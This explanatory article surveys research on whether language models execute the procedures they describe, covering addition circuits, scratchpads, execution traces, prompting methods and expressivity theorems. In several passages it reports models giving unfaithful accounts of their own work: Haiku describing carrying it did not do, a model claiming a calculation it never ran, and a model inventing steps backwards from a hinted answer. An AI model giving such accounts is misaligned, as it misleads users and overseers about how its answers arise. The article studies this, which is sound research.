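# Written step-by-step execution in language models: is the stated algorithm the one that runs?

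## What does it mean for a model to run the algorithm it states?

Written step-by-step execution is a way of getting a language model to carry out a procedure, such as long addition, by having it write each intermediate result before it gives an answer. A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Such models can often describe a textbook procedure correctly, but researchers have found clear cases in which the models don't follow the procedure they describe. Writing out the steps seems to remove this problem, because the procedure then takes place on the page, where anyone can check it. How far it does so depends on what "running an algorithm" means for a language model.

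### Tokens, passes and algorithms

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or other characters. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and the software picks one. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass has the same depth of computation whether the problem is 2+2 or the product of two ten-digit numbers.

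To produce a longer text, the software appends the new token and runs the network again on the result. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as a recursion:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

Here $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one pass of the network together with the choice of a token, and $\oplus$ means "append". Only the tokens carry information from one pass to the next. (The software also stores earlier internal results in a key-value cache, but the network could recompute them from the tokens, so the cache only saves time.) Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board before each reset. That person can still solve long problems by leaving intermediate results on the board, but will do much of the work without writing it down and may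 use some abbreviations that mean nothing to anyone else.

An algorithm here means a rule that updates a state and is the same for every input. In long addition, the state consists of the column you have reached, the digits you have written so far and the carry. The rule is to add the two digits in the column and the carry, write down the last digit of the result, carry 1 if the result is ten or more, and move one column to the left. The same rule handles 36+59 and a sum of two forty-digit numbers. A table of the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers would give the same answers for those pairs, but it has no carry and no entries for three-digit numbers.

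So right answers don't settle which algorithm a system runs. Philosophers have long had the same problem with brains. An early answer, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) starts from, is that the states of the physical system must map to states of the algorithm so that whenever the system changes state, the algorithm makes the corresponding move. The newer proposal adds a causal condition. Under the definition that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses for neural networks, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if the mapping reaches every state of the algorithm and if interventions on the algorithm have the same effect as interventions on the network. For long addition, this means finding whatever in the network represents the carry and switching it from 1 to 0, which should lower the tens digit by one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins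 Computational Explanation* points out that if the constraints on the mapping are too lax, we may credit the system with far more representations than it has.

### Adding 36 and 59

The explain–execute gap is the difference between the procedure a model describes and the computation that produces its answer. One of the most closely documented cases involves adding two small numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute for the MLP neurons, made of 30 million units called features. A feature often responds to one recognisable property of the text. For a given prompt, the team can draw a graph of how features influence one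 another and the output. For addition, they also plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which makes it fairly clear what the feature responds to.

For 36+59, the graph splits into two paths. On the path for approximate size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The paths then combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

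The last-digit path matches part of the schoolbook method, since it amounts to the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. But the carry is missing. In long addition, you can't settle the tens digit until you know whether the ones column carries a 1. In the graph, the rough path approximates the sum without the result from the ones column. The two methods would be hard to tell apart from their answers, even the wrong ones. Dropping the carry in long addition gives 85, but so does a rough estimate that slips to 88, because the nearest number ending in 5 is 85.

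The team then asked the model for the sum in one word, got 95, and asked it briefly how it had arrived at that answer. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They drew the graph for this conversation too and found the same input, lookup and sum features behind the 95. So being in a conversation had not made the model switch to long addition.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, written by people who carried the one. It learns to add through whatever weight changes made its predictions of numbers more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, notes that the model had no human explanations to imitate when learning to do the addition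 itself. The explanation it learns therefore need not match the method it learns. The problem extends beyond arithmetic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) observes that a model's explanations of its decisions may have no relation to the computation behind them, and asks whether further training could fix this.

Each graph is a hypothesis about the real network, because it describes a substitute network that only approximates the real one. The team tests these hypotheses by intervening in the real network. The method gave its inventors satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. For addition, one test uses the feature for 6 plus 9, which is also active when the model completes an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of that volume is 1959 plus 36, and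 the model correctly predicts 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A table of last digits should produce this change, so the result is good evidence that the last-digit path is real. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to be unusual in how it adds. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as several parallel computations, none of which settles the answer alone.

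### 9.11 and 9.9

A model can also describe the correct method and still get the answer wrong, the reverse of the addition case. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked two models, both since superseded, whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger because 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which is true but supports the opposite answer. GPT-4o also said 9.11 is larger and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet when Zhang asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly said to line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left. Claude Sonnet 4 even used this same pair as its example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

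The behavioural finding is solid enough, since the transcripts alone can establish it. Zhang also claims that explaining and executing use separate pathways inside the network, but the evidence for that is much weaker. It comes from a different and older model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. Zhang wrote each of 250 arithmetic problems as a one-sentence instruction, an equation such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and a short word problem with its result. The model's internal representations of the instructions clustered well away from those of the other two forms, both in a two-dimensional projection and as measured by the distances between cluster averages.

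But how-to sentences and equations are very different kinds of text, so you would expect the model to represent them in different places whether or not it uses separate machinery for them. The equations also already included their answers, so the model had no need to compute them when Zhang took the measurements. And nobody changed one of the supposed pathways to see how that affected the answers.

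*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports an intervention on a closely related problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, and always correctly when the layout was plainer. Copying layer 10's attention output from the successful run into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction made the successful run fail. Sandoval concludes that the layouts reconfigure shared components rather than switch on separate circuits, which does not fit well with Zhang's account. However, this is also a single-author preprint. The error appeared in only two of the five pairs tested, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11. Sandoval also compared two ways of asking for an answer, whereas Zhang compared asking for an answer with asking for an explanation. It is still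 not known what happens inside a model when it explains the rule and then breaks it.

### Why a scratchpad looks like an exception

In both cases the description is separate from the computation, which is hidden. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) proposed putting the two in the same place. They argued that models do badly at long calculations at least partly because they usually have to produce the answer in one forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers. So they trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a prescribed procedure, in text they called a scratchpad, before giving the answer.

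Nye and colleagues give the example of 29+57. The model first copies out the sum with a carry of 0. On the next line, it writes a 6 and a carry of 1 for the ones column. Then it writes 86 and a carry of 0, followed by the answer. The carry, which had no place in Claude 3.5 Haiku's method, is now written down, so at the tens column the model can look it up through attention instead of holding it in its internal activations. The written carry must also be either 0 or 1, which Nye and colleagues hoped would stop small errors from building up.

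A scratchpad both reports the computation to a reader and serves as the working memory for it. Haiku's explanation that it carried the one could be false without affecting its answer, because it had already written 95. A false entry in a scratchpad, however, should make the answer wrong. This is a reason to think that when a model uses a scratchpad, the stated algorithm is the one that runs.

Levy and colleagues think the inference is too quick, and they use the Catalan numbers as an example. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first can be calculated from all those before it. To find the next number, you write out the list so far, write it backwards underneath, multiply the two numbers in each column and add the products. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

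If a program writes each number down and reads the whole list back before computing the next one, it needs every entry on the list to get to 42. But you can't tell from the list whether it used this rule or a quite different one. The program might even add ten to everything it writes and subtract ten from everything it reads. Its list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and would work just as well.

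The worry about private codes is the weaker of the two for scratchpads like Nye and colleagues'. A designer fixed the format and trained the model on correct examples of it, so a written carry of 1 very probably functions as a carry of 1. Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on ordinary language pushes models towards using words in their ordinary senses. The other worry remains, because the page shows what each pass produced but not how.

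### Three claims in one

The claim that a model runs the algorithm it states combines three claims that need separate tests. Here $f$ is the stated rule, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are the states the model writes.

- **Trace validity.** The model has copied the input correctly, and $s_{t+1} = f(s_t)$ at every step. A short program can check this.
- **Causal use of the trace.** If someone replaces a written state $s_t$ with a different one, $s'$, the model goes on to write $f(s')$, then $f(f(s'))$, and gives the answer that follows from them.
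- **Step match.** The step computation, meaning the unwritten work that produces $s_{t+1}$ from the text before it, implements $f$ in the causal sense above, and does so for any state it might meet.

For 36+59, a valid trace is "6+9=15, write 5, carry 1; 3+5+1=9, write 9; answer 95." Suppose a model writes this but had in effect already settled on 95 by the two-path method. If we change the written carry to 0 and let the model continue, long addition requires 3+5+0=8 and an answer of 85. A model that still answers 95 wrote a valid trace but did not use that carry. It may have noticed and corrected the planted mistake, which may be a good thing, but the 95 still came from somewhere other than the written state.

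A model can also use a trace that is invalid. For example, a model adding 36 and 59 might write 6+9=14, put down the 4, carry the 1 and end on 94. The answer is wrong because a step was wrong, as we would expect if the model uses the steps. The trace can be invalid for the sum in the question even if the model adds correctly. If it miscopies 59 as 58 and then applies the rule without error, it also gets 94.

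A trace can be valid and causally used even when the model computes a step by a different rule from the one it states. For example, a model might write a carry of 1 whenever either ones digit is a 9, without adding the digits. On 36+59 this gives the correct carry, which the model then reads from the trace when it adds the tens column. But the same shortcut would wrongly produce a carry on 20+19 and miss the one needed on 47+38. Since 36+59 alone can't reveal the shortcut, finding it requires testing sums where it fails or examining the network's internals. Step match can also hold without causal use, if the model derives each line from the one above by the stated rule but computes its final answer directly from the question.

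The model's computation needs to match the stated algorithm only at the level of detail the algorithm specifies. "Add the digits and the carry" doesn't specify how to add 6 and 9, and most people do it from memory. There are only two hundred combinations of two digits and a carry, and a model that had memorized them all would still be carrying out the step. So although Haiku's last-digit features are not part of long addition when they work alongside a rough estimate of the whole sum, using them to add the digits within a single column would be consistent with it.

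Who stated the procedure and when the trace appeared determine which of these claims can be tested. When a designer states a rule exactly, in training examples or in a prompt, a program can generate the correct trace and compare it with the model's line by line. When the model states the procedure, the rule is whatever its words imply, and someone has to decide how strictly to read them.

Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Each token depends only on the text before it, so the explanation can't have contributed to the 95. The only thing left to test is whether the explanation, which is a valid trace of long addition, describes how Haiku got the answer.

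A model could be using a trace that it writes before the answer, but the order doesn't guarantee that it is. Anthropic gives three examples in which the model wrote out its own steps. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, so the written reasoning matched something inside the model. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result, though it still wrote those steps before the answer.

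## How are models taught to write out a procedure and follow it?

Nye and colleagues took models that had already learned from web pages and dialogue and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a particular task. They used 100,000 sums with the working written out, and never stated the rule of long addition to the models. Each example paired an input with a target, the text the model should learn to produce. The exact target for 29+57, the sum described earlier, is shown below without the tags that open and close the scratchpad.

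| Written line | What it records |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Both numbers in full, no answer digits yet, and a carry of 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | The ones column is done: 9 and 7 have gone, 6 is the first answer digit, and the carry is 1 |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | The tens column is done: 2+5+1 gives 8, and no digits remain to add |
| `0 8 6` | The last carry, which is 0, goes in front of the answer digits |
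| `8 6` | The answer, written after the scratchpad closes |

The working lines all have the same layout. The digits still to be added come before the comma, the answer digits so far come after it, and the carry follows the "C". Spaces between the digits make each one a separate token. The model can write each line from the previous one alone. But the sum 9+7=16 isn't written out, so the model has to compute "6" and "C: 1" from 9, 7 and a carry of 0 inside the network, and it must have learned from the examples when to carry.

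Nye and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to add numbers of one to eight digits. They then tested the models on new sums of the same lengths and on sums with nine and ten digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could do new sums of the trained lengths, while models trained to give only the answer failed even at the largest size. On the longer sums, the answer-only models failed completely, and the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

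A model trained on worked sums sees much more about addition than one trained on answers alone, which might by itself explain the difference. To check, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad, so the advantage seems to have depended on writing out the steps while solving each sum.

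### From sums to programs

The steps in a scratchpad can also be larger than one column of digits. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. Nye and colleagues tested this on a model of 137 billion parameters with few-shot prompting, which meant putting four worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%. A fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters scored 31.8% without the scratchpad and 50.7% with it. About half its answers were still wrong, and the scratchpad doesn't show the work within each term. For example, 2x³ at x = 7 takes three multiplications, but the model writes only the result.

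Someone has to design these formats by hand for every new task. Computer programs can avoid this, because the software that runs a program can also produce its trace. In the format that Nye and colleagues used for Python, the trace alternates between the line of code that has just run and the current values of the variables. Training can build the rule for addition into the model's weights, because that rule is always the same. With programs, the rule is part of the input and differs from one program to the next, so the model has to learn to carry out whatever rule it is given.

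Nye and colleagues began with short artificial programs made of small integers, loops and conditions. With few-shot prompting, accuracy was 11% for direct answers and 26.5% with a trace, but the second figure depends on a change in the scoring. The trace was supposed to end by giving the result under the name "output", and the model kept using `v0`, the variable's name in the program. The researchers accepted `v0`; under the original rule, the model would have scored roughly zero. The change seems fair for measuring whether the model can run the program, but the model had not learned the prescribed format from three examples. With fine-tuning, accuracy was 20% for direct answers and 41.5% with a trace.

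On programs written by people, the scratchpad at first did worse. The programs came from MBPP, a collection of 1,000 short Python problems with three test inputs each, and the test used the 212 whose traces were short enough for the model to write. A program counted as right only if all three outputs were correct. After fine-tuning on 374 other problems, the scratchpad model got 5% of the programs right and the direct model 10%. On single runs, the scratchpad model was slightly ahead, at 24.6% against 22.0%. But only 6.7% of its runs had a trace without any mistake, so most of its correct outputs came at the end of a faulty trace.

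The model had too few traces to train on, so Nye and colleagues had the original model write 80 attempts at each training problem. They ran the attempts and recorded the traces of those that didn't crash, which gave them 17,000 new programs. An attempt didn't have to solve its problem, because even an incorrect program has a correct trace. They then added 670,904 traces of programs that people had submitted to coding sites, and about 9 million examples of a single line of code. A single-line example might give b = 15 and the line `b = b // 2`, with b = 7 as the target.

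| Training data | Programs right, direct | Programs right, scratchpad | Runs with correct output, scratchpad | Runs with faultless trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | 10.3% | 5.1% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| With the model's own programs added | 5.1% | 17.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| With submitted programs and single lines also added | not tested | 26.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

The extra programs lowered the direct model's score but more than tripled the scratchpad model's. The gap between the scratchpad model's output and trace scores, shown in the last two columns, fell from about 18 points to 9 and then to 4, so by the end a correct output nearly always followed a correct trace. The single-line examples contain no trace, yet adding them to the model's own programs, without the submitted ones, raised the score from 17.3% to 23.4%. Part of the difficulty must therefore have been in executing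 individual lines, separate from keeping track of the program's position.

### Traces in the training of code models

Later teams kept the idea and used far more data. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the Python scratchpad on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model. They collected about 300,000 functions and over 1.5 million runs, and allowed traces of up to 8,192 tokens, up from 512 in the original. They tested the model mainly on CruxEval, a benchmark that involves predicting the output of short Python functions. The model scored 49.3% when fine-tuned to answer directly and 78.7% when fine-tuned to write traces.

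Long runs are a problem for this format because the trace keeps growing. One remedy is to write only the variables that have changed, which scored 79.7%. Another, which Armengol-Estapé and colleagues call a dynamic scratchpad, gives the model only the program and the current state, has it write the next state, and then discards the old one. The state therefore has to include information that the model could previously get from the history. For example, if a loop runs through the letters a, b, a, the current letter "a" isn't enough to tell whether the loop is starting or about to end, so the team had the model record how many iterations the loop had completed.

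On CruxEval, the dynamic scratchpad scored 73.3%, compared with 78.7% for the full trace, though it could complete some runs of up to 14,000 steps. With the full trace, only 75.5% of answers were right and had correct working, whereas every right answer from the dynamic scratchpad had correct working. This may partly explain the gap in scores. A model can apparently recover from a mistake when earlier states are still on the page, but the dynamic scratchpad replaces each state with the next, so a mistake overwrites the only correct record.

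These experiments added traces to a finished model. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025), in *CWM*, put them into the main body of training. The team first trained Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. In the next stage, of 5 trillion tokens, 30% came from the team's own recordings of programs and coding sessions, including traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The trace format resembles the scratchpad for Python, with an ellipsis in place of any variable that hasn't changed.

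The team also had another language model rewrite traces as ordinary prose, which produced 75 million descriptions of runs of single functions. Prose can leave out uninteresting iterations of a loop and include the purpose of a line. The team dropped rewrites that ended with the wrong output, but a rewrite with an error in the middle and the right output at the end would pass this filter. The strict traces have a stronger guarantee because Python itself produced every value in them.

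CWM scored 94.3% on predicting outputs in CruxEval, but we can't tell from this score how much the traces helped, because the final model had also had a lot of other reasoning training. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using two small open models fine-tuned with and without prose traces of this sort. The traces raised CruxEval scores from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

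The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Each model reasoned in its own way about what a program would print, earning +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. After this stage, earlier training on traces made less difference. On programs written for competition problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the larger model correctly predicted 79.7% of outputs with the earlier trace training and 75.7% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 66.4% and 57.1%.

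A model can learn much of this skill from rewards for correct output, without being shown example traces. But this training ties the written steps less closely to the stated algorithm, because the reward depends only on the final output, whether or not the steps before it are valid. Training on Python's own traces, by contrast, gives the model a correct version of every line.

Maimon and colleagues used the skill to let a model check its own code without running it. The model writes a solution, predicts its output on the sample tests, and revises the code if the prediction looks wrong. On 282 competition problems, a version of CWM that they trained to do this solved 63.2%, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems. With real test results instead of predictions, the figure was 65.3%. They name heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms,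 as the main weakness. One line of Python can require such a calculation, whereas each column of long addition involves at most two digits and a carry.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

A hundred thousand worked sums make it fairly clear when to carry, but a prompt has room for only a few. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) point out that a few examples can fit more than one rule. Take 182+376 in the scratchpad format. The ones column, 2+6, gives a carry of 0, the tens column, 8+7, gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds column gives 0 again. The correct rule is to carry 1 when a column adds up to ten or more. But a rule that carries 1 whenever one digit is odd and the other is even also fits all three columns, and so does a rule that always carries out of the tens column and no other.

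Their solution, algorithmic prompting, is to write the rule into the working wherever it applies. For 128+367, the prompt first writes the numbers as the lists [1,2,8] and [3,6,7] and counts their digits. For the ones column, it picks out the 8 and the 7, adds them to the carry to get 15, and states that 15 is more than 10. It then divides 15 by ten, puts the remainder, 5, in the answer, and shows the calculation of the new carry, (15−5)/10 = 1. After the last column, it states that the addition is finished because no digits are left and the carry is 0.

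The prompt's two other sums cover different cases. In 9980+29 the second number has fewer digits, and in 802+7145 the first does. The final carry in 9980+29 also adds a new digit at the front, giving 10009.

At every step, the prompt writes out the digits that remain, [1,2,8], then [1,2], then [1], so that the model always takes the last one. A person adding on paper moves from the third digit to the second to the first, but picking out a digit at a changing position is an unusual operation for a language model. Copying these lists became the model's most common source of error. The scratchpad for 29+57 also drops the digits it has used, but without an explanation of that step.

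Zhou and colleagues tested the prompt on code-davinci-002, a code model from OpenAI that could handle 8,000 tokens at a time. The three examples had answers of up to five digits. The 2,000 test sums had answers of up to 19 digits, beyond which the working no longer fitted. They compared several other prompts:

- The few-shot prompt gave the same three sums with their answers and no working.
- The chain-of-thought prompt gave looser working that the model had generated itself, such as 128+300+67 = 428+67 = 495.
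- The instruction-only prompt explained long addition correctly in general terms but didn't work through a sum.
- The scratchpad prompt used the format of Nye and colleagues without any fine-tuning.

Algorithmic prompting was nearly perfect over most of the range and still reached 90.5% accuracy on 19-digit answers. The few-shot prompt, the next best at that length, reached 9.5%. Accuracy also fell with length for the chain-of-thought and instruction-only prompts. The instruction-only prompt states the rule correctly and in full, but the model still did not follow it reliably.

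The plain scratchpad did extremely badly, even though the same format had worked well in fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it is rigid enough to stop the model from using memorised answers, but not clear enough to convey the rule. When they added the missing arithmetic to each line, so that it read 8+7+0=15 before giving the digit and the carry, accuracy rose sharply, which supports the second part of their explanation.

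They also tested changes to the full prompt. Accuracy fell when they gave the value of the carry without its calculation, and when they stopped copying out the remaining digits. Removing most of the English but not the symbols lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing the labels "Len" and "Max", for length and maximum, with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO" lowered it more, and replacing them with the misleading "Str" and "Min" lowered it a lot. In a strictly formal procedure, the name of an operation shouldn't matter if every example shows what it does, so the model was evidently also relying on what the words usually mean.

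To test whether the algorithmic prompt worked simply because it was long, Zhou and colleagues took a related task that mixed addition and subtraction and filled a few-shot prompt with enough problems and answers, without worked steps, to match the algorithmic prompt's length. This longer few-shot prompt did no better than the short version. When they put the same kind of error into every step of the algorithmic prompt's examples, accuracy on addition fell close to zero.

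The method also worked for other procedures, though the results varied more. At the longest lengths compared, accuracy was 65.6% on subtraction and 79.7% on multiplication, while the best alternative reached 16.7% and 5.5%. On parity, which means saying whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. After two examples of adding two numbers, the model needed only one more example to extend the procedure to longer lists of numbers.

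These longer sums sometimes ran past the 8,000-token limit. Each step restates the lists, the carry and the answer so far, so Zhou and colleagues could delete everything except the last complete step and have the model continue from there. This let the model finish a good share of the unfinished sums. The dynamic scratchpad later used the same kind of deletion at every step.

### Addition inside a word problem

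A procedure taught this way can interfere with other skills. Zhou and colleagues tested a model on 108 school word problems that need only addition, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Two examples carried a flag and did the addition column by column, while the other six carried a different flag and gave each sum directly. When a test question carried the flag for column-by-column addition, the model became much worse at working out what to add. With the other flag it did about as well as usual, even though the column-by-column examples were still in the prompt. Writing a plan of the solution first helped only partly.

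Zhou and colleagues then split the two jobs between two copies of the model. One read the problem and marked any sum it needed, and the other, given the algorithmic prompt, did the addition and sent back the result. On 50 problems with larger numbers, this raised the share of correct additions from 61.9% to 98.4%, and the share of problems solved from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the share of problems the first copy set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%. Its context no longer contained any column working, so they attributed the drop to the special markers it had to write around each sum. The drop amounts to six or seven problems, too few to be sure of the size of the effect.

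### Prompts that prescribe a format

More recent work on prompting often prescribes a sequence of checks rather than a worked calculation. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their system raises average accuracy on 86 algorithmic tasks from 26.8% to 93.8%. The system also uses a second component that checks each step, a third that goes back when a step breaks a rule, a vote over several attempts, and reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to the prompt alone. In their analysis, the repeated checking contributes most.

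They do test a prompt by itself on the N-Queens puzzle, which asks for N queens to be placed on an N-by-N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Each model saw a board with one queen missing and had to give that queen's column. The plain prompt asked for little more than that. The structured prompt listed the three constraints, required the model to check a candidate column against every queen on the board, fixed the answer format, and included worked examples on small boards. Across seven models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, average accuracy was 37.4% with the plain prompt and 90.0% with the structured one.

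The gain is large, but the structured prompt changed four things at once, and Xu and colleagues scored only the column given as the final answer. The puzzle also has a shortcut. The queens already on the board occupy every column but one, and every test board had a solution, so the free column must be the answer. With queens in columns 2, 4 and 1 of a four-by-four board, the last one has to go in column 3. A model could write out all the diagonal checks the prompt requires but get its answer by finding the missing column number.

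## Why can written steps do what a single pass cannot?

A model can find the column of a missing queen in one forward pass because it can check all the columns at the same time. When running a program, however, it often needs the result of one line before it can run the next, and the number of layers limits how many of these dependent steps fit into a pass.

Within a single pass, each layer can use only what lower layers have produced, at its own position or earlier ones. In a model with 60 layers, the longest chain of dependent operations is therefore 60 layers long, however long the prompt. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so the next pass starts with a result that took a whole pass to compute. Over 100 written tokens, a chain can run through about 6,000 layers.

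### Parity in one pass and in many

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The obvious algorithm reads the string from left to right and keeps a running parity, which flips at every 1. Another algorithm computes the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, then does the same with the results until one value is left.

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
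| The string | 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Running parity after each bit | 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Pairing, round 1 | 1 0 1 1 |
| Pairing, round 2 | 1 0 |
| Pairing, round 3 | 1 |

With written steps, the model can use the first algorithm on any string that fits in its context. At each step, it only has to keep its place in the string and combine the last parity it wrote with the next bit.

In a single pass, the running parity would have to be passed from layer to layer. If each layer handled one bit, a 60-layer model could handle at most 60 bits. Combining the bits in pairs is much faster, because each round halves the number of values. Even at two layers per round, 60 layers would be enough for 2³⁰ bits, about a billion. So the depth limit doesn't stop a model from computing parity in one pass, but it does force the model to use a different algorithm from the one most people would state. Boman (2026),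 in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, cites earlier work showing that transformers can find such shallow shortcuts instead of following the apparent steps of a procedure.

The network can also compute parity by counting. Attention can average over the string to get the proportion of ones, and the network can then work out whether the count is odd. But in a string of 1,000 bits, the averages for 500 and 501 ones are 0.500 and 0.501, and the difference shrinks as the string grows. Longer strings therefore require more numerical precision, which is why precision matters so much in the theory.

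### What the theorems establish

The main theorems apply when the input grows without limit and the number of layers stays fixed. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the input's length. They considered machines that read a sequence once and have a fixed number of states. Parity needs two states, and tracking five cups as someone rearranges them needs 120, one for each possible order.

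Counting won't work for the cups, because the order of the moves matters. Pairing still works, but it needs more layers as the sequence grows. Under a widely believed conjecture about circuits, no fixed number of layers can do the job in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the power of the model depends on how much it may write:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little.
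- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate every machine of this kind.
- If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Their constructions rely on a simplified attention that uses only the best-matching positions. The results for longer sequences of written steps also need a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers between layers.

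*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Guhao Feng and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. With the same kind of precision, and under the same conjecture, a model of fixed depth can't give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A model of constant size can solve both kinds of problem by writing out the derivation.

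Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, instead held the precision constant. One pass of such a model can't even compute parity for long enough strings, a result that doesn't depend on a conjecture. If the model's width grows with the logarithm of the input's length, T written steps let it compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, in effect by writing down the output of one gate at a time.

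Real networks use ordinary attention and round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that networks with these features can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the network writes one token that gives the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. The network's depth and width have to grow, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

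They also considered a model that periodically stops, writes a summary, and continues from the summary alone, much as the dynamic scratchpad does. The network size required then depends on how much memory the program needs, not on how long it runs. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles. The models reliably solved very hard puzzles when they used summaries, but models of the same size without summaries failed once the written steps got too long. A larger model helped, as their theorem suggests, while going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

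The positive results all show that some setting of the weights would work, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that transformers are hard to train to simulate machines with a fixed number of states, even where theory shows that they could.

### The necessity argument

The theorems suggest an argument for trusting written steps. If a task needs more serial steps than one pass allows, some of the intermediate state must pass through the text, since the tokens are the only route from the last layer back to the first. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, where opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything a person could interpret, such as a written token.

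To calculate the depth, they break the network down into operations on at most two numbers and count the longest chain. Adding eight numbers, for example, counts as three steps because the additions can be done in pairs. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Much of this depth comes from the large sums inside each layer, so these figures don't represent thousands of steps of reasoning. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's bound.

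In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that no open-source model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on their version of the measure, and that depth has grown slowly over recent years. There is little evidence about closed models, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

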